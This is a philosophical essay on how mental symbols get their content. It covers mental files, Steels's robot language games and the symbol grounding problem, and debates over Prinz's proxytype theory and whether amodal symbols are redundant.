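Some philosophers think a symbol can name a mental file, which is a store of information. In 2008 Fodor suggested that a symbol in Mentalese also names a file. Suppose Anna meets a dog called Rex and starts a file on him, recording that he is brown and lives at number 12. Her symbol REX occurs in her thoughts about him and also gives her access to the file. This would explain how a symbol with no internal structure can bring a lot of knowledge to mind. It also explains how someone can think of one thing in two ways. If Anna hears a dog barking every night and doesn't realise it is Rex, she has two files on the same dog, and can wonder whether Rex is the one keeping her awake.

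REX doesn't get its content from the file, because it can refer to a dog that the information doesn't fit. Suppose a neighbour tells Anna lies about Rex that all happen to be true of Max, a dog she has never come across. Her file now fits Max better than Rex, but it is still about Rex, and most of it is false. François Recanati therefore holds that a file refers to the thing its owner stands in the right relation to for gaining information, whether or not the information is accurate. On Fodor's account, too, a file's contents don't determine what its name refers to.

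If that is right, REX labels a file, but both the symbol and the file get their content from a relation to the dog. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, quotes an earlier paper of his that makes this claim about object files, the visual system's records of particular things. The earlier paper proposed that the causal connection between object files and the world solves the grounding problem.

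Davidsson's 1995 design for an artificial agent had a similar structure. *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Taddeo and Floridi, 2005) describes each concept in the design as having a name, a representation for recognising instances, and an encyclopaedic store for drawing inferences. The store might be the largest part of the concept, but the agent needs the recogniser to find the things the store is about.

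### Words and learned interfaces

The philosopher Christopher Viger argues in *The acquired language of thought hypothesis* (2007) that people acquire their inner symbols, whereas Fodor thought Mentalese was innate. Viger distinguishes the acquired symbols from what he calls presentations, and counts only the symbols as cognitive.

Viger builds on Milner and Goodale's theory that the brain has separate visual routes for recognising things and for guiding movement. He proposes that precise interfaces between cognitive systems become active when someone recognises an object. A child builds these interfaces as she learns, partly from other people's teaching, how to deal with the things around her. Her symbol for dogs stands for them because it is connected to the interface that dogs activate. The symbol is therefore a label attached to an interface, and public words help produce the label. In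 a later research project, described in the Rotman Institute of Philosophy's *Acquired Language of Thought*, Viger holds that the brain encodes words so that they activate hubs, which link its many local networks.

The social part of this theory gives some reason to say that a child's symbol means *dog* and not *dog or fox*, because her parents correct her when she calls a fox a dog. But the parents' word already has content, which they presumably got from their own parents, and the first speakers had nobody to teach them. Viger avoids an endless series of teachers because dogs themselves activate the interface, but foxes at dusk may activate it too. If the parents' corrections rule out foxes, then the pupil's content depends on the teacher's, which was Fodor's objection to Dretske's learning period.

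### Steels's language games

Robots can learn from each other instead of from human teachers. In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, the computer scientist Luc Steels (2008) calls a symbol grounded if there is a method, such as a perceptual classifier, for deciding which objects it applies to. By this standard Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s, already had grounded symbols, since it could obey a command to approach the big pyramid in the next room. But its designers had worked out what counted as big and as a pyramid, and programmed this in. Later robots learned words from examples, but people chose the examples and took the words from a human language. Steels thinks the meanings came from people in both cases, and he wanted robots to form their own.

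His robots play language games, which are routine exchanges with a shared goal, such as drawing another robot's attention to an object. In the colour game, two robots walk up to a table of coloured samples. One becomes the speaker and chooses a sample, say a red one beside a green one and a blue one. It looks for a category, which is a region of colours around a typical case, that fits the red sample and neither of the others. If it has no such category, it creates one. It then says its word for the category. If it has no word, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado".

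The hearer looks up "wabado" and points to the sample that fits its own category for the word. The round succeeds if this is the sample the speaker chose. A hearer that doesn't know the word uses the feedback from the failed round to guess its meaning. After a success, the robots strengthen the link between word and category and weaken competing links. After a failure, they weaken the link they used. The robots therefore use successful words more often, which makes those words more successful still.

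Steels reports that a population of 20 agents settled on a common vocabulary in this way and communicated with almost total success. The agents' colour categories also grew more alike, though never identical. Agents that sorted colours without talking about them also learned to tell the samples apart, but their categories varied much more from agent to agent. Using the labels therefore changed the categories they labelled, as it did in Harnad's networks.

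Nobody gave the robots their words or told them where red ends and orange begins. Steels therefore claims that the grounding problem has an effective solution, "if there is ever going to be one". He limits the claim to words for things that can be perceived, and thinks perception will never ground words such as "serendipity".

### Did the designers supply the meaning?

Taddeo and Floridi set a strict test for such claims, the zero semantical commitment condition. To solve the grounding problem, an artificial agent must not start with any semantic resources or receive any from someone who already has them. It may have things such as cameras, motors and learning procedures, provided that none of them comes with meaning built in.

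To show how demanding this is, Taddeo and Floridi imagine a robot called PERC, built to Harnad's plan, which watches the world through a video camera and arrives at the category "quadruped animal". If a trainer corrected its network, the grouping came from the trainer. If the network learned without correction, people still had to build in its biases and check whether its results made sense. Artificial evolution doesn't help either, because a programmer writes the formula that determines which agents survive. Taddeo and Floridi review eight proposals and conclude that all of them fail, including one from Paul Vogt, whose robots also played language games and developed a vocabulary with no words or categories programmed in.

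Steels's own experiments are not among the eight, but Müller puts them to a similar test. He accepts that Steels gave the robots abilities and not meanings. However, he asks who the robots' success is a success for. The designers decided that pointing to the same sample counted as success, and chose settings that made it likely. Since Taddeo and Floridi reject other robots for having built-in goals, Steels's robots should presumably be rejected too.

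Müller thinks the condition cannot be met. Using a symbol means being able to use it rightly or wrongly, and he argues that nothing counts as right or wrong for an agent without goals. He applies this to Taddeo and Floridi's own later solution, in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007). On their theory, the first meanings of an agent's symbols are the internal states that accompany actions such as following a wall, and the agent has no goal in acting. Müller replies that an agent without goals is like a sunflower turning towards the sun, which Floridi agrees has no semantics. If the agent does have goals, it breaks the condition.

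Human beings would fail this condition too. Babies are born with biases that evolution gave them, and they learn words from parents who already know what the words mean, yet no one concludes that a child's word "dog" is meaningless. The condition confuses how a symbol got its content with what gives it that content now. A designer's help is a problem only if the symbol still needs the designer to interpret it. If Steels and his team left, "wabado" would still lead one robot to point at the sample that another had chosen. A book with no readers left would have nothing comparable to connect its words to things.

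The colour game also helps somewhat with the distality problem. Two robots standing in different places receive different camera images, but a round succeeds only if they pick out the same sample. This is a reason to say "wabado" is about the colour of samples rather than the state of a camera. The content is modest, since the robots in this game use colours only to pick out samples.

Müller also remarks that a model of lactation produces no milk, and sees no sign that Steels's robots understand anything. He distinguishes the "hard" problem of how anything physical gives rise to meaning from the "easy" problem of reproducing what meaning does for behaviour. He ties the hard problem to consciousness, and thinks Steels addressed only the easy one. Having content seems to fall between the two, since it takes more than the right behaviour but doesn't require consciousness. Steels explains very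 well how a group could come to share labels for its categories, but he more or less takes for granted that the categories are about colours, because his definition of a grounded symbol already assumes a method that applies to objects.

### Is a label's content only on loan?

In Harnad's robot, the symbol "zebra" gets its content from the symbols "horse" and "stripes", which are inside the same robot. Its content can still be intrinsic because, unlike the content of a word on a page, it doesn't depend on an outside interpreter. Similarly, a person's thought about zebras would be just as much her own if she had put it together from thoughts about horses and stripes.

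Labelling can't explain all content, because a label can only pass on content that something else already has. If "zebra" gets its content from "horse", and "horse" gets its content from "animal" and "hoof", the chain must end somewhere, because nobody can store infinitely many symbols. Nor can it just lead back to "zebra", as definitions do in Harnad's Chinese dictionary. At least one symbol in every such circle must get its content in another way.

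All four versions ultimately rely on a causal connection with things in the world. Horses set off a detector, Rex provides the information in Anna's file, dogs activate an interface, and a red sample falls within a robot's category. Labelling therefore depends on some kind of tracking, and it does not solve the problems of tracking. A horse detector might still represent horse-shaped patterns rather than horses, and attaching a name to it does not determine which it represents.

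Labelling extends the range of things a thinker can represent. With a few hundred symbols that track things and a way to combine them, she could have symbols for many things that have never affected her, including some that don't exist.

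## Why does Prinz think amodal symbols are an idle extra?

On both the tracking account and the labelling account, an arbitrary symbol for dogs needs some mechanism that connects it to dogs. In *Furnishing the Mind* (2002), Jesse Prinz argues that a mind with such a mechanism does not also need the symbol, because the mechanism can serve as the concept.

Prinz wants to revive the empiricism of John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher who held that all concepts come from experience. He claims that every human concept is a copy of a perceptual representation or a combination of such copies. This is a claim about the vehicles of thought, and unlike some other forms of empiricism, it doesn't require people to justify their beliefs by what they see and hear. It also allows for innate concepts as long as they are perceptual, such as any inborn detectors babies might have for shapes and colours.

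### Indicators and detectors

Prinz calls a symbol like Fodor's DOG an indicator. An indicator is an unstructured item under the lawful control of some property, so DOG becomes active when there are dogs about and works like a label for them. A detector is the mechanism that links the indicator to the property. Detectors have a structure, and a dog detector responds to dogs because of that structure. Prinz's argument has seven steps:

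1. A concept refers to things of a certain kind because those things reliably cause it to become active.
2. They can do this only if the thinker has a mechanism for detecting them.
3. Detecting mechanisms are perceptual.
4. Every amodal indicator that refers to something therefore comes with a perceptual detector.
5. The detector also explains how people sort things into categories, which a bare label cannot explain.
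6. A theory with detectors alone is simpler than a theory with both detectors and indicators.
7. It is therefore better to say that the concept is the detector.

Prinz takes the first step of his argument from Fodor, whose account of reference he considers the most promising available. He disagrees with Fodor only in holding that concepts have internal structure.

Suppose Anna sees a dog in the park. Her visual system picks up its outline, coat and gait, which match features she has stored from earlier dogs. On Fodor's theory, the match then activates the symbol DOG. If a surgeon removed only DOG, Anna's stored features would still match dogs and little else, so dogs would still have lawful control over something in her head. She could also still tell dogs from cats, because she does that by matching features. Prinz concludes that DOG was not needed for either purpose.

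In *¿Puede el neo-empirismo de conceptos prescindir de representaciones amodales?*, Haimovici describes two further advantages that Prinz claims for detectors. The first is that a detector takes part directly in the causal relation that gives a concept its content, whereas DOG relies on something outside itself. The second is that a detector is less arbitrary, since its structure partly matches what it detects. Neither advantage helps much with reference, because an arbitrary symbol can refer as well as an image can, and what Anna's concept refers to doesn't obviously depend on whether we count the connecting mechanism as part of the concept.

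The fifth step also gives Prinz less support than it seems to. A critical notice of the book, also titled *Furnishing the Mind* (2006), points out that Fodor's theory is only about what makes a concept the concept it is. Fodor can agree that people use their beliefs and other concepts to sort animals, while denying that any of these are parts of the concept DOG. This would also explain why two people with the same concept often sort things differently. Fodor also accepts that people have detectors, so both theories can explain sorting, and most of Prinz's case then depends on simplicity.

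The 2006 reviewer also has doubts about the third step. Even if the senses may play a part whenever something in the world affects a thought, the whole detecting mechanism need not be perceptual. A physicist detecting electrons might see only a mark on a screen, and without a great deal of theory the mark would not lead her to think of electrons. Prinz holds that people can track far more properties through perception than they can perceive directly, and electrons would be an example. But if the physicist's theory consists of amodal sentences, part of her detector is amodal. Prinz therefore has to show that her theory is perceptual too, which is a large part of what he set out to prove.

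### Proxytypes

Prinz defines the senses as dedicated input systems. Each sense responds to its own class of inputs from outside the brain, as vision responds to wavelengths of light, and has its own neural pathways and its own kind of representation. Memory stores copies of these representations and links them. Someone who has watched a gorilla beat its chest and heard another one roar may link the two memories in a long-term network. She may also learn which features are most useful, for example that gorillas are easier to recognise by torso width than by arm length.

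Prinz takes concepts to be the parts of thoughts, and thoughts occur in working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person has in mind at the moment. The concept therefore can't be the whole network. Someone who thinks that dogs wag their tails activates only a small part of her dog network, and this part, which Prinz calls a proxytype, stands in for dogs in her thought. Activating a proxytype is generally much like perceiving the thing it stands for, so he describes thinking as a kind of simulation.

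People use different proxytypes in different contexts. A diner and a scuba diver will probably represent fish differently. When nothing in the context suggests a particular proxytype, people use a default one, which contains the features they have encountered most often in things of that kind.

As Haimovici explains, Prinz counts a stored copy of a perceptual representation as a concept only if the thinker can activate it from within, without the stimulus that first produced it. When Anna looks at a dog, her visual system represents it, but Prinz does not count this state as a concept. She meets his condition when she thinks about dogs at her desk with no dog in sight. By this standard, the state that makes a frog snap at flies would be a concept only if the frog could also activate it when there was nothing to snap at.

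Haimovici also notices that Prinz sometimes calls concepts mechanisms and sometimes calls them representations. Strictly speaking, a representation is only part of a detecting mechanism. A stored picture of a dog detects nothing until some process compares it with what the eyes take in. So the proxytype that replaces DOG is a piece of the stored material that the detector in step 7 uses, not quite the detector itself.

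Prinz also allows a proxytype to be a mental representation of a word. Anna might think about dogs by hearing the word "dog" in her head. This representation is perceptual because it is auditory, but it resembles dogs no more than an amodal symbol does. Prinz's theory therefore permits arbitrary symbols, provided they are in the format of one of the senses.

### How a proxytype gets its content

Prinz places two conditions on what a concept refers to. First, things of the relevant kind must covary lawfully with the concept, meaning that they would activate it in all nearby possible worlds where the thinker has it. Second, something of that kind, which Prinz calls the incipient cause, must actually have caused the concept's first activations.

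The first condition alone would be too broad, because a glass of gin can make someone think of water. The second excludes gin because water first caused the concept. Similarly, foxes at dusk may activate Anna's dog concept, but a dog first caused it.

This resembles Dretske's idea that the learning period determines content. Fodor objected to Dretske that a fox could have set off the symbol on the last day of training. Prinz can reply that no fox did, and that his second condition concerns only what actually happened. He also needs to identify only when learning begins, not when it ends.

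The two conditions do not by themselves exclude the content *dog or fox at dusk*. Every dog is also a dog-or-fox-at-dusk, so the animal that first caused Anna's concept satisfies this description too. Prinz needs to limit which kinds can count, and his distinction between real and nominal content seems to provide that limit. The real content of a concept is the hidden essence of a kind, which for gold is being the element with atomic number 79. Its nominal content is the set of appearances by which people recognise the kind, such as gold's yellow colour and shine. A proxytype detects appearances, but it refers to the essence behind them. Dogs and foxes at dusk presumably share no essence of their own that would make them a single kind.

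The distinction between nominal and real content also helps with Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. Twin Earth's rivers contain a liquid, XYZ, that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Someone on Earth and her double on Twin Earth could have the same proxytype for the liquid they drink. On Prinz's theory, their concepts have the same nominal content but different real contents, because different liquids caused them.

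Cain objects that things have more than one sort of essence. A child's first samples of milk share both a chemical composition and a biological role, since a mammal made each of them to feed its young. Cain thinks only the role makes something milk. The liquid that mammals on Twin Earth produce for their young would be milk, even though it is largely XYZ. A perfect chemical copy that robots mixed in a laboratory would not be milk. For water, the chemistry matters instead.

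Prinz accepts evidence that people believe in hidden essences. In one experiment, the psychologist Frank Keil told people that someone had altered a raccoon until it looked and behaved like a skunk, and adults and children over seven still called it a raccoon. But a belief that milk has some hidden nature doesn't settle whether that nature is chemical or biological. Cain's objection seems right, although it would apply equally to an amodal symbol for milk with the same causal history. Prinz acknowledges that one could accept his theory of content and reject proxytypes.

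### Do people share their concepts?

Prinz's argument succeeds only if detectors can do everything else that concepts do. He says it depends on answering two objections from Fodor. One is that people recognise the same thing in different ways. If concepts are detectors, a vet who knows dogs by their anatomy and a blind person who knows them by their bark have different concepts, so it is unclear how they can both understand the sentence "The dog is ill". Psychological explanations also rely on shared concepts. If we say that many people went to the library because they wanted a book and believed they could find one there, we explain all their trips only if they share the concepts of books and libraries. On Fodor's theory, people can share these concepts even if they recognise books and libraries in different ways.

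Prinz answers that different proxytypes can have the same real content, so the vet and the blind person can both refer to dogs. He also thinks people's default proxytypes are similar. A default tends to include features that are striking, shared by most members of the category, or good evidence of membership. Most dogs have four legs, for example, and a bark is good evidence that an animal is a dog. Features that meet these conditions for Anna will probably meet them for her neighbour. Prinz admits that defaults won't match perfectly, because people have different theories about the world, so he claims only that they are similar.

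The 2006 reviewer complains that Prinz had rejected other theories for failing the strict requirement that people's concepts be the same. This is a fair criticism of how Prinz compares his theory with its rivals, but it does not show that the requirement was right, and people do seem to communicate with concepts that match only roughly. Rice (2013), in *Concept Empiricism, Content, and Compositionality*, allows that people's concepts may have different vehicles as long as they refer to almost the same things, but denies that proxytypes meet even this condition.

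Rice imagines Alice, who has only ever met Great Danes. When she meets a Chihuahua, it probably won't activate any of her dog proxytypes. By Prinz's first condition, these proxytypes refer to Great Danes and not to dogs in general. The second condition gives the same result, because Great Danes caused them. People who have met many breeds have a similar problem. Some of their proxytypes resemble Great Danes and others resemble Chihuahuas, so they refer to different animals. Default proxytypes don't solve the problem either. A grandmother like Tina Turner would not activate a default grandmother proxytype with grey hair and glasses.

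Any theory that ties reference to causes must allow for some misses, such as a dog that nobody recognises on a dark night. But a Great Dane proxytype regularly misses Chihuahuas, even in good light. Rice points out that amodal symbols don't have this problem, because an image of either a Great Dane or a Chihuahua could activate DOG. If he is right, the amodal symbol is not idle, since it is the only item that dogs of all kinds activate.

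Prinz gives a different account in a 2005 paper, which Rice discusses. He concedes that a sheepdog might not activate his representation of a Pomeranian. But this representation belongs to a mental file of dog representations, and dogs in general cause him to open the file. Prinz therefore says that each representation in the file refers to whatever the whole file reliably detects.

Rice replies that the file as a whole never becomes active, because working memory can hold only a few of its items at a time. He adds that even if the file did refer to dogs, Prinz has not explained how an item drawn from it comes to refer to dogs too. The first reply is not decisive, because opening the dog file could count as one kind of event even if a different item becomes active each time, and dogs might reliably cause events of that kind.

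But Prinz has to say what makes all these items parts of one file. Cain describes the links between them as causal, in that activating one item tends to activate the others. For most people, however, thinking of a dog also tends to bring to mind leads, cats and postmen. Haimovici asks what makes the proxytype for a guard dog and the one for a dog in the Arctic instances of the same concept, and argues that Prinz needs an indicator to answer. A label on every item in the dog file would do, which is close to Fodor's suggestion that a symbol in Mentalese names a file. Prinz could instead say that memories of one category are linked in a special way, but he would have to describe that link without assuming that the memories are all about dogs.

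Files can also pick up stray items. If Anna once mistook a fox for a dog and stored a picture of it, the fox helped to build her dog file. Cain concludes that the file would then be about a broader category than dogs. Prinz can reply that a dog started the file and only first causes count. This reply works if the two conditions apply to the whole file, but not if they apply to each stored item, because the first cause of the stored picture was a fox.

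### Pet fish

Fodor's other objection is that detectors do not combine in the way that concepts do. Someone who has the concepts of pets and of fish can combine them to think about pet fish. With amodal symbols this is straightforward, because PET FISH refers to whatever PET and FISH both refer to. But people typically recognise pets by features such as fur and four legs, and might recognise fish by features that fit a large grey trout. Neither set of features is much use for recognising a goldfish in a bowl, so the best detector of pet fish is not a combination of the best detectors of pets and of fish.

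Prinz accepts that people's idea of a typical pet fish has features that their ideas of typical pets and typical fish lack, but he denies that this matters. Fodor's argument for thoughts with reusable parts starts from people's ability to think new thoughts and to recombine old ones. Prinz argues that explaining this ability requires only that people can build a complex concept out of its parts, not that they always do.

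Prinz's model of how people form complex concepts has three stages, which he calls retrieval, composition and analysis. Someone who hears the phrase "pet fish" first searches her memory, and if she has seen goldfish in bowls, she may find a suitable proxytype. If the search fails, she combines the default proxytypes for the two words by rule. For "purple apple", she might take her default apple, replace red with purple, and give the colour the greatest possible weight. With other phrases, she might pool the most striking features of both defaults. She then checks the result against her general knowledge, removing inconsistencies and filling gaps. For example, she might conclude that an apartment dog is quiet. She relies on combination alone only when she has no relevant knowledge.

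Rice has three criticisms of this model. The first is that a combined concept inherits the limits of the defaults it combines. If Anna's default for cows responds only to some cows, then her combined concept of brown cows will refer only to some brown cows. Saying that a complex concept refers to whatever falls under both of its parts wouldn't help, because a goldfish may fall under neither the default for pets nor the default for fish. Whether this criticism succeeds depends on the earlier dispute about files. If each default refers to everything its file detects, the two defaults refer to all pets and all fish, and only pet fish, and all of them, fall under both.

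The second criticism is that general knowledge varies from person to person, so people will form different complex concepts even from similar parts. Someone might object that people with similar concepts usually have similar knowledge. Rice answers that people can't work out that pet fish live in bowls just from knowing about pets and about fish, and have to learn it from pet fish.

Rice's third criticism is about how people recombine the parts of their thoughts. He argues that we can explain why they do this so regularly only if having a complex concept usually means having its parts available for other thoughts. A proxytype for pet fish lacks the fur and four legs of the default pet, so nobody could recover that default from it. Prinz might reply that anyone who combined the two concepts must have had both, but on his own model people often retrieve the complex concept from memory rather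 than combining its parts. Someone could also learn to recognise pet fish without having much idea of other pets.

The philosopher Philip Robbins denied in 2005 that concepts have to meet this requirement. He thought it enough that most people who have a complex concept also happen to have its parts. Rice thinks the pattern in people's thinking is too regular to merely happen to hold. He leaves the full defence to others, and concludes only that if most concepts must meet the requirement, proxytypes cannot be concepts.

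Even if Prinz could answer all three criticisms, he would have explained only phrases. The reviewer cannot see how proxytypes could make up a whole thought, which needs something like a subject and a predicate. An image of a brown dog, for example, does not distinguish the idea of a brown dog from the belief that the dog is brown, though only the belief can be true or false. Cain adds that people reason in long chains of such thoughts, as when a parent running late works out a new route to the school, and Fodor's symbols were meant to explain such reasoning.

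### Barsalou's complaints

Prinz builds on Barsalou's 1999 argument that amodal symbols are redundant. Barsalou considers the proposal, which he attributes to Harnad and others, that perceptual memories connect amodal symbols to the world. On this proposal, seeing a dog activates a person's memories of dogs, which activate the amodal symbol. When she later uses the symbol in thought, she understands it because it reactivates those memories. Barsalou asks why she couldn't just think with the memories.

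Prinz's argument starts from what a symbol refers to, whereas Barsalou is more concerned with how a thinker understands it. Suppose someone imagines a future event, and nothing around her corresponds to the symbols in her head. Barsalou wonders how she could have any sense of what she is thinking about if her mind handles those symbols only by their form. His concern is closer to Searle's worry about the Chinese room than to the question of reference.

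Barsalou credits defenders of amodal symbols with showing that a conceptual system must be able to combine symbols and form propositions, among other things. His argument that amodal symbols are redundant, like Prinz's, works only if perceptual symbols can do these things too. His account of propositions is more definite than the one Prinz's critics attack. He proposes that memories of dogs become organised into a "simulator", which can produce any number of simulations of dogs. When someone applies this simulator to an animal in front of her, she represents that animal as a dog. Her representation has something like a subject and a predicate, and it may be wrong. It is harder to see how the proposal would cover the parent's reasoning about the route to school.

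He also complains that there is little direct evidence for amodal symbols, and that nobody has explained how the brain turns perceptual states into them. The second complaint seems too strong, because his own example of a simple neural network shows how learning can turn a pattern of perceived features into an arbitrary internal pattern. He is more convincing when he asks for evidence that the brain does this.

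Finally, Barsalou thinks amodal theories are too flexible to test. People who scan a mental image take longer to move between points that are further apart, as one would expect if they were using something like a picture. Defenders of amodal symbols can account for the delay, but only after someone has discovered it. Barsalou thinks a theory deserves more credit for predicting a result than for explaining it afterwards. That seems right, but Prinz's theory is also quite flexible, since he allows a proxytype to be a picture, a mixture of representations from several senses, or just the sound of a word.

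## Does Prinz's argument show that amodal symbols are empty, or only that they are unneeded?

Prinz concludes that a mind with perceptual detectors doesn't need amodal symbols. His argument doesn't support the much stronger claim that such symbols are about nothing. In the fourth step he allows that an amodal indicator can refer to something, as long as a detector connects it to the world. Anna's symbol DOG would meet both of his conditions for referring to dogs, since dogs activate it in nearby possible worlds and a dog was the first thing to activate it. Similarly, a light that comes on whenever a smoke alarm's siren sounds is unnecessary if everyone in the house can hear the siren, but it still indicates smoke.

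The arbitrary form of amodal symbols doesn't make them empty either. In *The Modal—Amodal Distinction in the Debate on Conceptual Format*, Haimovici (2018) finds the word "arbitrary" misleading because once a symbol has acquired content, by whatever means, its relation to what it is about is no longer arbitrary.

Someone could still use a function-based theory of content to argue that an idle symbol is empty. On Dretske's later theory, DOG is about dogs only if it has acquired the function of indicating them. A symbol that never affected what Anna thought or did could hardly have acquired a function, so it might have no content. But Prinz doesn't explain content by functions, and the argument wouldn't apply to a symbol that guided even a few of Anna's inferences.

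According to the second step of Prinz's argument, an amodal symbol with no detector would refer to nothing. The same is true of a mental picture that nothing in the world could activate. Both would fail to refer because they lack a connection to the world, regardless of their format.

### Is the detector part of the concept?

Fodor can accept the first six steps of the argument and reject the seventh. He can say that the detector is only a sustaining mechanism, which keeps DOG connected to dogs without being part of the concept. Rice similarly holds that perceptual copies in general may help people with conceptual tasks, but that this is no reason to identify them with concepts.

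Suppose Anna goes blind and learns to recognise dogs by their bark and the feel of their coats. On Fodor's theory, a new mechanism links her old symbol to dogs. Her beliefs about dogs contain that symbol, so they survive the change. On Prinz's theory, she has new proxytypes that refer to the same animals as her old ones. Both theories imply that she is still thinking about dogs. But Prinz needs to explain why the new proxytypes belong to the same concept as the old ones, whereas Fodor can point to the symbol. If Prinz's explanation requires a symbol too, his theory is no simpler than Fodor's.

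### What makes many proxytypes one concept?

Prinz answers that all of Anna's dog proxytypes come from one network in her long-term memory, which, as Cain explains, she built up through her dealings with dogs. But, as with mental files, it is hard to say where this network ends.

Prinz distinguishes several kinds of link between representations. One kind joins a view of a whole animal to a close-up of its head, another joins its look to its sound, and a third joins things that usually occur together, such as gorillas and bananas. The kind that matters here, which he calls a predicative link, is a disposition to transfer features from one representation to another. If Anna learns that bulldogs can catch a certain disease, she may expect the same of poodles. Prinz counts two representations as instances of one concept if predicative links connect them to the same network.

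Haimovici adapts an objection to this from the philosopher Dan Ryder. A picture of a bulldog has links to fleas, parks and vets as well as to other dogs. Prinz would say that only the links to other dogs are predicative, but his definition doesn't restrict the transfer of features to members of one category. Anna would transfer four legs from a Chihuahua to a horse, a rat or a hippopotamus, but she wouldn't transfer the Chihuahua's size or colour to a Great Dane. Prinz could reply that only deeper features, such as diseases, count. But Anna presumably transfers those because she already takes the two animals to be of one kind, and the links were supposed to explain how she groups them.

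The problem is sharper in another of Prinz's own examples, in which a man believes that two different people are called Farrakhan but knows nothing else about either. Prinz says that the man has two distinct representations in long-term memory, like two empty folders. Elsewhere he insists that the mind contains no real folders, only items associated with one another. Haimovici replies that in this case there are no associated items to tell the folders apart. Something must distinguish them, and she thinks it has to be an amodal label.

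Prinz might say that the man has stored two auditory copies of the sound "Farrakhan", which would keep the format perceptual. But the copies sound the same, so the man's two concepts would differ only in which copy they use. Each copy would therefore work just as an arbitrary label does.

Haimovici also asks whether Prinz could identify concepts by their content. If he identifies them by real content, then Anna's concept of Rex and her concept of the dog that barks every night are the same concept, because both refer to Rex. If he identifies them by nominal content, then the concepts of water on Earth and Twin Earth are the same, because the two liquids look alike. Prinz uses both kinds of content, but they divide concepts differently.

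De Rosa (2005), in *Prinz's Problematic Proxytypes*, argues that Prinz's theory faces a dilemma. Prinz claims to combine a Fodor-style account of reference with concepts that have a meaningful structure. De Rosa thinks either the theory is new but can't explain what concepts refer to and how two concepts of one thing can differ, or it explains these things but isn't new. Haimovici reaches a similar conclusion by another route, which helps show how the dilemma might arise. If the concept is the proxytype, the theory is new, but a proxytype on its own seems to represent only appearances. If the concept is whatever unites all the representations that track dogs, it can refer to dogs, but then it looks a lot like Fodor's symbol with a file attached.

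Meurer (2017) objects that De Rosa misreads Prinz as identifying concepts with whole networks in long-term memory. He seems right, since a proxytype is only the active part of a network. But correcting the mistake doesn't remove the difficulty, because different parts are active on different occasions, and Prinz still has to explain why they belong to one concept.

### Does Prinz explain what a proxytype refers to?

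Prinz claims that one advantage of detectors is that they play a direct part in giving a concept its content. This claim depends on his account of how concepts get content, and Artiga argues in *Prinz's Naturalistic Theory of Intentional Content* that the account fails for several reasons.

Suppose a monarch butterfly was the first thing to activate John's concept MONARCH, and monarchs activate it in all nearby possible worlds. Every monarch is also a butterfly and an insect, so butterflies and insects meet both of Prinz's conditions too. Limiting the candidates to natural kinds doesn't help, because all three are natural kinds.

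Prinz adds tests to deal with such problems. A concept represents a kind if members of the kind would still activate it if they looked different. It represents an appearance if they would not. It represents an individual if, among things that look exactly alike, at most one would activate it. These tests might show that MONARCH represents a kind rather than an appearance, but they don't show which kind.

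Artiga tries to improve on them by considering the nearest possible worlds that contain butterflies but no monarchs. If the butterflies there activate John's concept, it means *butterfly*; otherwise, it means *monarch*. But John can make mistakes in those worlds too. If he mistook another orange butterfly for a monarch, the test would wrongly count this as evidence that his concept means *butterfly*. Prinz can set such mistakes aside in the actual world because only the first cause counts, but he has no similar way to do so in other worlds.

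Prinz's appeal to the first cause creates a separate problem. If John has always applied one concept to two similar kinds of tree, the concept seems to cover both, but on Prinz's theory it refers only to the kind he happened to see first. In another of Artiga's cases, John forms a concept on seeing an alligator, never sees another alligator, and becomes an expert on crocodiles. The theory implies that his concept is still about alligators and that he has misapplied it to every crocodile he has studied.

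Prinz has two answers to the second case. One is that John forms a new concept at some point, but then his mistakes would have to end suddenly at a particular crocodile, perhaps the fifty-sixth. The other is to accept the result and compare concepts to tools, since a fly swatter is still a fly swatter when someone uses it as a paperweight. Artiga points out that it is a fly swatter because somebody intended it to be one, and a theory that explains content by causes can't appeal to intentions. A fly swatter can also become a paperweight without ceasing to be a fly swatter, whereas on Prinz's theory John's concept is about alligators and not crocodiles.

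Artiga's last worry is about circularity. Trees would activate John's concept TREE in nearby worlds, but perhaps only because the concept already means *tree*. Artiga thinks the same worry applies to Fodor's asymmetric dependence.

These are good objections to Prinz's theory of reference, especially the one about monarchs. But they apply equally to an arbitrary symbol that meets the same two conditions, so they don't show that amodal symbols refer better than proxytypes do. They do weaken the claim that detectors have an advantage in explaining content. If Prinz hasn't explained how a detector comes to refer to monarchs, he can't explain how the concept MONARCH refers to them by making the detector part of that concept.

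### Electrons and truth

Prinz offers several ways for perceptual representations to serve in thoughts about things we can't perceive, such as electrons and truth. People can use metaphors taken from experience, rely on their skill with words, or detect something imperceptible through its perceptible signs. Haimovici points out that, by Prinz's own account, metaphors and verbal skills help people reason but don't connect a concept to the world. That connection has to come from signs, which may include instrument readings and other people's words.

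A physicist might take a trail of vapour in a cloud chamber as the sign of an electron. A cloud chamber is a container of gas that condenses along the path of a charged particle. Most people have never heard of cloud chambers. On Prinz's account, they think of electrons using the word "electron" and rely on experts to connect the word to electrons. Haimovici replies that Prinz must then explain how words refer, and that his account depends entirely on the experts' own concept.

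If the physicist thinks of electrons using a stored picture of a trail, it isn't clear how her concept of electrons differs from her concept of trails. Prinz answers that the two concepts would behave differently in other circumstances. If she could see electrons through special lenses, her electron concept would respond to what she saw through them, while her trail concept would still respond to trails. Haimovici thinks this concedes that nothing distinguishes the two concepts in the actual world. That is a little unfair, since things can differ now in what they would do later, as salt and sand do before anyone puts them in water. But the difference needs some basis, and two identical pictures wouldn't respond differently to the lenses, so the physicist must have something besides the picture.

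The physicist might have the words "electron" and "vapour trail". Prinz counts representations of words as perceptual because he regards the language faculty as a dedicated input system. Haimovici thinks this leaves Prinz with a dilemma. If words are perceptual, then some perceptual representations are as arbitrary as Fodor's symbols, and Prinz can't claim that detectors are less arbitrary. If words are amodal, then some concepts have amodal parts. The physicist might instead know that electrons cause the trails. But to represent that fact, she must already be able to represent electrons, and the physicists who first looked for electrons in cloud chambers were probably thinking about them before they saw any trails.

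Prinz explains the concept of truth by an operation that compares what someone expects, given her beliefs, with what she perceives. But a driver who sees what looks like a pool of water on a hot road, and knows it is a mirage, can think that there is no water. Her concept of truth must therefore involve more than a match with what she perceives. Prinz replies that a match is a reliable sign of truth but not the same thing. He then has to distinguish the concept of truth from the concept of a match, as he did with electrons and trails.

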